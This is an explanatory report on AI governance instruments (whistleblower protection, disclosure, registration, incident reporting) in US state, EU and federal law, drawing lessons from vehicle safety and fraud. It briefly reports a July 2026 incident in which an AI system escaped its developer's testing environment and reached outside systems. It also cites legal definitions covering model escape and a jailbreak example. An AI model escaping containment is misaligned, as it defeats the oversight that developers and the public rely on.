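# Whistleblower protection, AI-use disclosure, registration and incident reporting: what AI governance can take from other industries

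## What are the four instruments, and why were they proposed for AI?

Whistleblower protection, AI-use disclosure, registration and incident reporting are four legal instruments for getting information about a product from the company that makes or uses it to the authorities or the public. Governments already use these instruments, or similar ones, for motor vehicles, drones, personal data and computer networks. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have included versions of them in AI laws, and a bill in the US Congress would add a federal version.

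All four instruments address a gap in knowledge between companies and outsiders. A carmaker, for example, usually learns of a weak brake hose from its own tests and warranty claims before the road-safety authority does, yet the authority has to decide whether the cars may stay on the road. AI developers, the organisations that build or train models, have the same advantage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described "systemic opacity" in the industry and found that outsiders know too little about where training data come from, how companies keep their models safe and secure, what they test before release and what the models do afterwards.

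Documents alone would not close the gap. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the companies also hold much of the relevant technical expertise, so an authority that had every test result might still need the developer's help to interpret them. A developer can also run a model inside the company for months before anyone outside hears of it. California's law addresses this by requiring the largest developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from using models internally every three months.

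### What each instrument reveals

A whistleblower is a person who learns of wrongdoing or danger through their work and reports it inside or outside the organisation, such as a nurse who tells the health inspectorate about falsified records. To bring out information that firms hide, whistleblower protection forbids employers to punish whistleblowers for a protected disclosure, meaning a report that the law shields because of its content, who makes it and who receives it.

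AI-use disclosure is a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, that AI made the content they see, or that AI was used in a decision about them. For example, a bank might put a notice at the top of its chat window saying that no human is typing. Bommasani and colleagues cite a Utah law that requires chatbots in a range of uses to identify themselves, and a California law that requires generative AI providers to add digital watermarks to their systems' output. Users cannot see this information for themselves, even though the company may have made no effort to conceal it.

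Registration is a duty to enter a system, or the organisation behind it, in a register kept by or for an authority. A car's number plate is an everyday example. It lets a police officer check that the car is registered and find out who is responsible for it, but it doesn't show whether the car is safe.

An incident report is a notice to an authority that a defined harmful or dangerous event has happened. If thieves copy a company's customer database, data-protection law in many countries requires the company to send such a notice, and often to notify the customers too. Every reporting law needs a reporting threshold, a test of an event's severity or type that determines whether anyone must report it. An important choice is whether the threshold includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks,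 defines incident reporting as documenting and sharing cases in which AI "has caused direct or indirect harm", a definition that excludes near misses.

The four instruments depend on one another more than their separate histories suggest. Forty crash reports imply a far higher crash rate in a fleet of two hundred cars than in one of two hundred thousand, and only a register or some other count shows the fleet's size. Disclosure, registration and incident reporting all rely on the company to report truthfully about itself. If it files nothing, its staff are the people most likely to know, so whistleblower protection also serves as a check on the other three.

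### How they reached AI policy

Researchers began to collect reports of AI failures before any law required it. The AI Incident Database, set up by the industry-backed Partnership on AI, held more than 2,000 reports of harm by the time *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) appeared. That paper noted that such databases left out anticipated risks, vulnerabilities and near misses, and had comparatively little on large-scale or catastrophic harm. It argued that developers should report safety information to trusted bodies in government and industry.

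A more prominent demand came the same year in the journal *Science*. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by the computer scientists Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, asked governments to require whistleblower protection, incident reporting and registration for advanced AI. Those requests did not include AI-use disclosure, which serves the person using the chatbot more than the regulator and entered US law largely through consumer protection.

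In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that existing law was of little use to them because ordinary whistleblower statutes protect people who report violations of the law, and the dangers these employees feared were not yet illegal.

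California turned the requests into law on its second attempt. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and asked three scholars to report on how the state should proceed. Bommasani and colleagues delivered the report in June 2025. They drew on the early governance of the internet, consumer products and energy policy. Under their approach, which they summed up as "trust but verify", companies would choose their safety practices but have to publish what they do, and outsiders would be given the means to check. They named whistleblower protection as a key instrument for this. They also recommended adverse event reporting (their term for incident reporting, borrowed from other fields) because even well-designed safety rules will miss some harms. They took no position on any particular bill. Three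 months after the report's release, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

Information duties became law where stricter rules had failed, partly because they let lawmakers act and gather evidence before deciding what the final rules should be. Lawmakers face what Singer, Bateman and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may lock in rules that do not work, and if they wait, serious harm may come first. Laws that mainly produce evidence are also easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine state, international and voluntary schemes, found that the heaviest state proposals had stalled while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice had become law. Nearly all of the nine protect whistleblowers and many require incident reports. Registration is not among the common elements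 CSIS lists.

Pressure grew in July 2026, when an AI system got out of its developer's testing environment and reached outside systems. Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the federal bill, said in a release from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

### The case against easy borrowing

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a 2024 article by Guha and colleagues in the *George Washington Law Review*, had already warned that some of these tools might not work for AI. It assessed four popular proposals for the United States: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It argues that such proposals are often misaligned with what people want from them, in two ways. First, a rule may not fit the harm that prompted it. For example, a register of large models does nothing by itself for a job applicant rejected by a biased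 screening tool. Second, the aims of a rule may conflict with one another, as when openness about a system weakens privacy or security.

The article also raises doubts about feasibility. A legislature has to define AI without including every piece of statistical software. An agency needs the staff and authority to enforce the rule. And engineers have not agreed on how to measure qualities such as trustworthiness, which makes it hard to say what a company should disclose or an auditor should check. The article concludes that reforming ordinary law would sometimes do more good than a special rule for AI.

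Several of its authors, including Bommasani, later worked on the California report, so the article is better read as a call for careful design than as a rejection of regulation. The proposals it assessed did not include whistleblower protection or incident reporting, two of the four instruments covered here.

The state laws that followed deal with the problem of definition by setting high thresholds. They apply only to models trained with a very large amount of computing, and most of their duties fall only on companies with very high revenue, so an authority can easily list the companies that qualify. But the objection about fit remains, because a hiring tool trained with a tiny fraction of that computing can still treat people unfairly, and none of these laws would cover it.

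### Five questions for judging a transfer

An instrument that works for cars or stolen data will also work for AI only under certain conditions, which its first users could often take for granted. Five questions help identify those conditions.

1. Can an authority identify and count the thing that the law covers? A car has a chassis number and remains the same car for twenty years. A developer can copy a model in seconds, retrain it, and supply it to thousands of other products. The federal bill counts a model's original training run together with any later "substantial modification", and leaves it to an official to decide what is substantial.

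2. Does someone within the law's reach hold the information? After a data theft the company usually has the server logs. With AI the knowledge is often split. The developer knows how the model behaved in testing, while the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use in its own work or service, may be the only one to see the harm. CSIS notes that SB 53 and New York's law bind developers alone.

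3. Is the trigger clear? Two engineers will normally agree on whether a car has crashed. They may well disagree on whether a model has evaded its developer's control, which is one of the events that the AI laws single out.

4. Can the recipient act on what it learns? A report is of little use to an office with no engineers to read it or no power to respond. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing regulators could handle many of the risks that incident reports bring up, and that a review of their powers would show where new ones are needed.

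5. Does the holder of the information gain or lose by complying? Reports can lead to penalties, lawsuits and bad press, whereas silence costs something only if someone finds out. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue at which a company counts as large. For an individual the sums look very different. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who left in 2024, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

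### The laws and their legal status

The three state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) estimates that only a few companies meet the thresholds today but that the number could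 rise quickly by 2030.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a more demanding bill. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53, though with a shorter deadline for incident reports. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, which adds a yearly independent audit. It also bars large frontier developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and the state publishes a list of those that have filed. None of the three laws requires AI-use disclosure, which states regulate through separate statutes such as Utah's.

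The EU AI Act has a far wider scope. One part covers general-purpose models. Its strictest duties start at about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, though the European AI Office can exempt a model above that threshold or apply them to one below it. Another part covers high-risk AI systems, those used for purposes that the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

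The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developers. Every developer above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer would also need a licensed outside body to assess it continuously. A new Commerce Department official would keep the public register and receive incident reports, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The advocacy group ARI objected in *Reps. Trahan and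 Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

The House has not voted on the bill. It was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two committees, according to the bill tracker LegiScan in *US HB9925* (2026). Targeted News Service reports that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

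How long the state laws last depends on preemption, the rule by which federal law displaces state law. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. Later attempts have come mostly from the executive branch, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes them. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that a federal scheme would override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act. None of these is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information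 Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law. But pressure can affect state law even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a lighter, notice-based law in May, before any court had decided the suits brought by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

Only Congress could settle the matter by statute. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The narrower bill they introduced in July would bar states from placing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. Whistleblower protection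 is not one of the three areas, so under that wording the states would lose their incident reports but probably keep their protections for employees. Trahan's November summary calls instead for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. Until Congress acts, the state laws remain valid. According to KPMG, they allow a developer to meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict.

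| Law | Who it covers | Which of the four instruments | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (over 10²⁶ operations); most duties only above $500 million revenue | Whistleblower protection, incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, on nearly the same definitions | Incident reports; no whistleblower protection, according to CSIS | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
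| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Whistleblower protection, registration, incident reports | Enacted mid-2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, after the Digital Omnibus | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems; developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties from about 10²⁵ operations | All four, with whistleblower protection through a separate EU directive | General-purpose model duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026; high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 |
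| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Developers over 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers by revenue and AI spending | Registration, incident reports | In committee since 23 July 2026; revised text pending |

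## Do whistleblower laws uncover danger in other industries?

Whistleblower laws have a long record in fraud but a short one in physical safety. Studies of corporate fraud show that employees expose a substantial minority of the large cases that come to light, and more often where the law pays them to report. The evidence on dangerous products consists mostly of individual cases. In one of the best documented, an engineer's disclosures about Hyundai and Kia engines led to penalties of $210 million.

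### The parts of a whistleblower law

The United States has no general federal law that protects whistleblowers in private companies. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork in which railway workers and food-plant workers have their own statutes, state laws protect many other employees, and courts sometimes help a person whose dismissal violates public policy. The statutes vary a good deal but have much the same parts.

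The US vehicle-safety whistleblower law protects only employees and contractors of carmakers, part suppliers and dealerships, so a mechanic at an independent garage is not covered. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends also protecting former employees, job applicants, board members and people whom the employer only suspects of whistleblowing.

Whistleblower laws usually protect only people who report violations of law. Illinois's general whistleblower statute also protects a person who reports a "substantial and specific danger" to employees or to public health or safety.

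Few laws require the whistleblower to be right. Illinois requires a good-faith belief, meaning an honest one. Many other statutes call for a reasonable belief, which Ganz and Koch define as one that a person of similar expertise would have held in the same circumstances. An engineer who honestly misreads a test result is protected under the Illinois rule, but under the stricter reasonable-belief rule only if a competent colleague could have made the same mistake.

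Legal protection also depends on who receives the report. California, for example, protects reports made to a government agency or within the company. US law gives much less protection to people who go to a newspaper. Even Ganz and Koch, who want strong whistleblower protection, advise against protecting disclosures to the press because doing so would be unprecedented in the US.

If the employer retaliates, the employee can usually complain to an agency or sue to recover lost pay or get the old job back. Many of these disputes depend on the burden of proof, because an employer can nearly always name some other reason for a dismissal. Ganz and Koch recommend a rule under which the employee has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

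A contract can undo these protections, because US courts usually let adults sign away their rights. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but LawAI notes that the agreement alone can scare people into silence. A statute solves this problem only if it makes such agreements unenforceable. Trade secrets need a separate provision. Since 2016, a federal law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law.

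Some laws add a reward.

### Protection alone, or protection with payment

The European Union chose to protect whistleblowers without paying them. Its Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, transport safety, data protection and the security of networks and information systems. It covers employees, contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. Companies with 50 or more workers must set up an internal reporting channel, but a whistleblower may go straight to the authorities.

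The recipient must acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch consider such deadlines essential because they believe the expectation that nobody will act is what most deters people from reporting. A whistleblower may also go public if the authority fails to act in time or if the public faces imminent danger. If a whistleblower shows that they suffered harm at work after reporting, the employer must prove that it had other grounds for its actions. No contract can waive these rights.

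The main American programmes combine protection with a share of the money collected. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, pays people whose original information leads to sanctions above $1 million between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports about 27,000 tips that year and awards of more than $60 million to 48 people. *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*, published by the advocacy outlet Whistleblower Network News, compares this with $255 million in 2024 and $600 million in 2023. The totals vary widely because a few very large cases dominate them. A single award of $279 million made up almost half of the 2023 total.

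The False Claims Act of 1863 lets a person who knows that a company has cheated the federal government sue on the government's behalf, in a *qui tam* suit. The government may take over the case or leave the whistleblower to pursue it alone. A company that loses owes three times the damage plus penalties, and the whistleblower typically receives 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits that year, and such suits accounted for $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. Some of that money has not been paid, because the total includes judgments under appeal, among them $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

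These suits face a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal court in Florida held that whistleblowers who sue for the government act as federal officers without being properly appointed. An appeals court overturned that ruling on 1 September 2026, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). But it told the lower court to consider a further argument, that the suits give private people executive power without enough presidential control. Three Supreme Court justices have expressed interest in the question. The government still favours rewards, and in October 2026 the Justice Department announced another programme, for reports of health-care offences and fraud on government programmes. Viviani (2026), in *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says*, reports that it is meant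 to pay a large part of each reward much faster.

The Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act of 2015 extended the securities model to the car industry, but it lets the regulator decide whether to pay a reward.

| | EU Whistleblower Directive | Dodd-Frank Act | False Claims Act | US vehicle-safety law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | People who learn of a breach through their work | Any individual | Any person | Employees and contractors of carmakers, part suppliers and dealerships |
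| What | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | Violations of securities law | False claims on federal money | Defects and violations likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury |
| To whom | Employer or authority; the public in some cases | SEC | Federal court and Justice Department | Road-safety regulator |
| Reward | None required | 10–30% of sanctions collected, if above $1 million | Typically 15–30% of the recovery | 10–30% of sanctions collected, if above $1 million, at the regulator's discretion |

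### The Hyundai and Kia engines

In August 2016 an engineer from Hyundai in South Korea brought documents about the company's Theta II engine to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The regulator keeps its whistleblowers anonymous, but Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021) names the engineer as Kim Gwang-ho. Connecting rods and other parts of the engine could break while the car was moving, causing it to lose all power. In the worst cases the broken parts punctured the engine block, oil leaked out and the car caught fire.

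Hyundai had already recalled some cars for the fault in 2015. Kim's evidence concerned how much the company knew and how far the problem extended. It included an internal report from Hyundai's quality strategy team to management, according to Insurance Journal (2021). NHTSA's *Whistleblower Award Determination* records that Kim had first raised the matter inside the company and was rebuffed.

In May 2017 NHTSA opened two investigations into whether Hyundai and its sister company Kia had recalled too few cars too late. It concluded that they had been late in recalling more than 1.6 million vehicles and had given it inaccurate information about the defects. Both companies signed settlements in November 2020. NHTSA announced that the settlements required Kia to create a US safety office under a chief safety officer and Hyundai to build a US test facility.

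The penalties came to $210 million, but the companies had to pay only part of that in cash.

| | Cash paid in January 2021 | To be spent on safety measures | Held back, payable after further violations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai | $54m | $40m | $46m | $140m |
| Kia | $27m | $16m | $27m | $70m |
| Both | $81m | $56m | $73m | $210m |

Kim asked for 30 per cent of the first two columns together, or 0.30 × $137 million = $41.1 million. NHTSA refused because the statute limits a reward to 30 per cent of sanctions "collected", and it had collected only the cash. It therefore paid the legal maximum of 0.30 × $81 million = $24.3 million. NHTSA also had a practical reason, which was that the vehicle programme has no separate fund for rewards and must pay them out of the penalty itself. In some other settlements the government had collected less than 30 per cent of the headline penalty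 in cash, so under Kim's reading it could have owed a whistleblower more than it received.

The regulator also promised Kim 30 per cent of any part of the $56 million that the companies later have to pay in cash, up to $16.8 million. It made no promise about the $73 million. The companies would owe that money only after a new violation, which a different whistleblower might reveal.

NHTSA called Kim's information "a primary impetus" for its inquiry and judged that it would probably not have learned some of the facts otherwise. NHTSA had reason to stress Kim's importance because it was explaining a maximum award, but the details support the claim. Kim explained how the Korean parent company made decisions, which no test of a broken engine could have revealed. But the process was slow, taking more than four years from Kim's visit to the penalties and another year to the award.

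The programme as a whole has a thin record. Congress gave NHTSA 18 months to write rules for it, but the final rule came in December 2024, about seven and a half years late, as Morgan Lewis' *NHTSA Promulgates Final Rule on Whistleblower Program* (2025) shows. NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* page lists no award except Kim's. Other reports may have led to recalls without a reward, since the law allows awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million. An employee whose warning led to a prompt recall and no fine would receive nothing, even though a prompt recall is better for drivers.

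### Cyber-security and drones

The False Claims Act applies to cyber-security when the government is the customer. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with software vulnerabilities and had falsely stated that the software met recognised security standards. Erica Lenore, a former director at the company, brought the suit and received $1.9 million, about 19 per cent of the settlement. The government argued that the claims were false whether or not any hacker had exploited the vulnerabilities. The settlement left the allegations unproved, but it shows how a whistleblower can reveal a weakness before an attack, when there is no incident to report. Lenore could not have brought such a suit over the same flaw in a machine sold only to private hospitals that billed no federal programme.

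The United States has no whistleblower statute specifically for drones, but general aviation law protects some drone workers. An act of 2000 protects employees of air carriers who report safety violations. It covers delivery companies that fly drones under an air-carrier certificate, but not a small firm that uses drones to photograph roofs. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive covers drones as part of transport safety.

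### Who exposes fraud, and what rewards change

The most detailed evidence on who exposes wrongdoing comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a study of large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, kept those against companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed cases that judges had dismissed or that had settled for small sums. This left 216 alleged frauds. For each, they read about 800 news articles to find out who had prompted its exposure. Often it was not the person the press celebrated. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive usually known as the whistleblower.

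In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's management exposed the fraud. Employees did so in 17 per cent of them, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, accounted for 14.5 per cent, industry regulators and the media for 13 per cent each, auditors for about 10 per cent and the SEC for 7 per cent. Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that employees come across evidence in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for it. The true share for employees may be higher, since some of the journalists and investors in the sample may have had secret tips from staff.

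The study measured the effect of rewards by comparing health care with other industries. Hospitals and drug companies earn much of their revenue from the government, so their employees can often sue under the False Claims Act and collect a share of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent elsewhere. The difference is statistically significant and remains so after controlling for other features of the industries. But the percentages imply that there were only about 17 health-care cases and that employees exposed seven of them, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

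*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Perez-Cavazos, 2021) provides a stronger test, using appeals-court rulings that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain under the False Claims Act. Higher expected rewards led to more suits, and to larger shares of suits that the government joined or that settled. If money had mainly attracted weak cases, those shares should have fallen.

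The evidence for protection alone is weaker. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies new protection from retaliation, and Dyck and colleagues found no sign that it affected who exposed fraud. But their sample ended only two years later, which gave employees little time to learn of the new right and trust it.

Employees in the same cases often alleged retaliation. The employee stayed anonymous in 45 per cent of the cases that employees exposed. Among those whose names became public, 82 per cent said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. These allegations come from perhaps fifteen people, all involved in major scandals, so the figure does not measure the risk to someone who reports a minor fault. Financial rewards depended on the type of fraud. Successful *qui tam* whistleblowers in the sample collected $46.7 million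 on average, while employees who exposed frauds on private investors could claim no such reward.

Advocates often quote a larger number for what whistleblowers achieve. Ganz and Koch, citing a 2018 law review article by Sonia Katyal, write that whistleblower protections "surface 40% of fraud", against 16.5 per cent for internal audits. The figures match a 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, the *Report to the Nations*, in which tips had uncovered 39.1 per cent of the cases and internal audits 16.5 per cent. The association had asked its members to describe the largest fraud each had recently investigated, and analysed 2,410 answers.

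The survey does not show that protection laws reveal 40 per cent of fraud. Employees supplied only about half of the tips, and others came from customers, suppliers and anonymous callers. Employee tips therefore uncovered around 20 per cent of the cases, close to the 17 per cent that Dyck and colleagues found. The sample includes only frauds that somebody detected and then paid an examiner to investigate. Most were thefts from employers, who want to discover them, whereas a company that conceals a defect wants it to stay hidden. The survey also did not compare places with and without whistleblower laws, so it cannot show what the laws contributed.

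### False reports, bypassed managers and reward-seekers

Critics of whistleblower laws worry that they encourage false or worthless reports. Reporting channels do receive many worthless reports. Two people sent about 12,000 of the SEC's 27,000 tips in 2025, after sending more than 14,000 the year before. Such tips take up staff time but earn their senders nothing. The commission denied awards to 275 people in 2025 and barred five from the programme for repeated frivolous claims. Plausible but mistaken accusations can do more damage, and the SEC's figures do not measure how many of those it receives. The best evidence again comes from fraud against the government. An earlier version of the study by Dyck and colleagues found that rewards improved detection of such fraud without increasing frivolous suits.

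Companies also fear that employees will go straight to the regulator before managers can fix the problem. Interviews with whistleblowers suggest that most raise the problem with their managers first. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 people who had brought successful federal suits. Of the 22 who worked inside the companies, 18 had first tried to resolve the matter internally. Whistleblowers have a reason to describe themselves as loyal, but Kim also tried to resolve the problem internally first.

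American law gives whistleblowers mixed incentives to report internally. The SEC doesn't require internal reporting, though it may pay more to those who do it, and NHTSA has to consider it when setting a reward. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only a manager has to rely on other laws for protection, so a careful lawyer will advise going to the SEC as well.

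Reward-seeking creates a different danger because the reward grows with the penalty. An employee might let a fraud grow before reporting it, or take part in it first. Both happen occasionally. In 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had delayed unreasonably and four because the whistleblower had joined in the misconduct or profited from it. Still, an investigator can check a report about an engine the same way even if its author wanted a $24 million reward. Ganz and Koch argue that the law should protect a report whatever its motive, since employers often attack motives to defeat valid claims.

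## What protection do people inside AI companies have?

Employees of AI companies in California have legal protection when they report a violation of the law. Since 1 January 2026, safety staff at frontier developers have also had protection when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Contractors and outside testers have much less protection, although companies often rely on them for safety tests. Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI. In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act gained protection on 2 August 2026.

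### Lawful but dangerous work

Most employees of the leading US developers work in California. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, a whistleblower statute older than any AI law, protects employees in every industry who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior. LawAI illustrates the statute's limits with a model that, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards), gives very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If the company releases the model anyway and this breaks no law, section 1102.5 does not protect a safety tester who alerts the government.

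The same gap exists in other industries, but it matters less there. Kim Gwang-ho, the Hyundai engineer, could point to a violation because US law requires carmakers to report safety defects and recall the cars. AI developers have few comparable duties.

Contracts have also kept people from speaking out. In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had told departing employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, to promise never to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts, or lose equity they had already earned. After Kokotajlo's refusal became news, OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms from future contracts. Employees' lawyers complained to the SEC, which forbids agreements that stop people from reporting securities violations.

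The "Right to Warn" letter, published that June, asked AI developers to give up such agreements, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with their boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. California has since written parts of the first two requests into law, but not the third.

### What SB 53 gives

The new protection for reporting dangers applies to a "covered employee", which the California Legislature defined as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety ...". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a court could read this narrowly, to mean the team that handles catastrophic risks, or broadly, to include anyone in information security. The broad reading is possible because stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can count as a critical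 safety incident.

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but not proof. The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow, however. LawAI points out that it oddly excludes a danger of 49 deaths, hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents, and a cyberattack of any size in which a person directs the model.

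A covered employee may also report a violation of SB 53 itself, and this may be the more useful right. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for biological dangers and then skips the test. Since 2026, that has been a violation of state law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it, including one with no safety role.

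The law protects reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention journalists or outside researchers, and LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. A developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent a protected report, and must tell covered employees about their rights, for example through a workplace notice.

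Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The person who made the report receives monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors, except those accused in a report, see the reports and the company's responses every quarter.

An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired them. The company might well guess who made the report, since few people may have access to the channel and the law doesn't forbid the company from trying to find out.

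An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and has to show only that their report contributed to the punishment, which is the burden-of-proof rule Ganz and Koch recommend. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. The court may award lawyers' fees.

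The state can fine an employer only up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Breaches of SB 53's other duties carry penalties of up to $1 million. LawAI is also unsure what would happen if someone reported a danger that broke no law, because the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases.

### Did late amendments hollow out the law?

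Earlier versions of SB 53 protected more people. An analysis written for the California Assembly says the mid-2025 text protected "employees and contractors of large developers". The final law leaves out contractors and gives only safety staff the right to report dangers that break no law. Winshell (2025), in the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this to late concessions and reports that opponents had objected strongly to the early whistleblower clauses. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the Public Press he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and a spokesperson declined to name the people and organisations involved.

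At least one of the changes strengthened the bill. The draft that LawAI analysed in 2025 set the threshold for a reportable risk at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final law lowered it to more than 50.

"Illusion" is too strong a word for what employees received. SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 intact, so every employee can still report violations, and it creates new violations to report. LawAI adds that the staff responsible for a risk are likely to make the best-informed reports about it. Even Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with providing a secure channel and requiring companies to post employees' rights.

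The criticism is much stronger in the case of contractors. Companies commonly hire them for evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are really an employee, but few people would risk their income on that argument.

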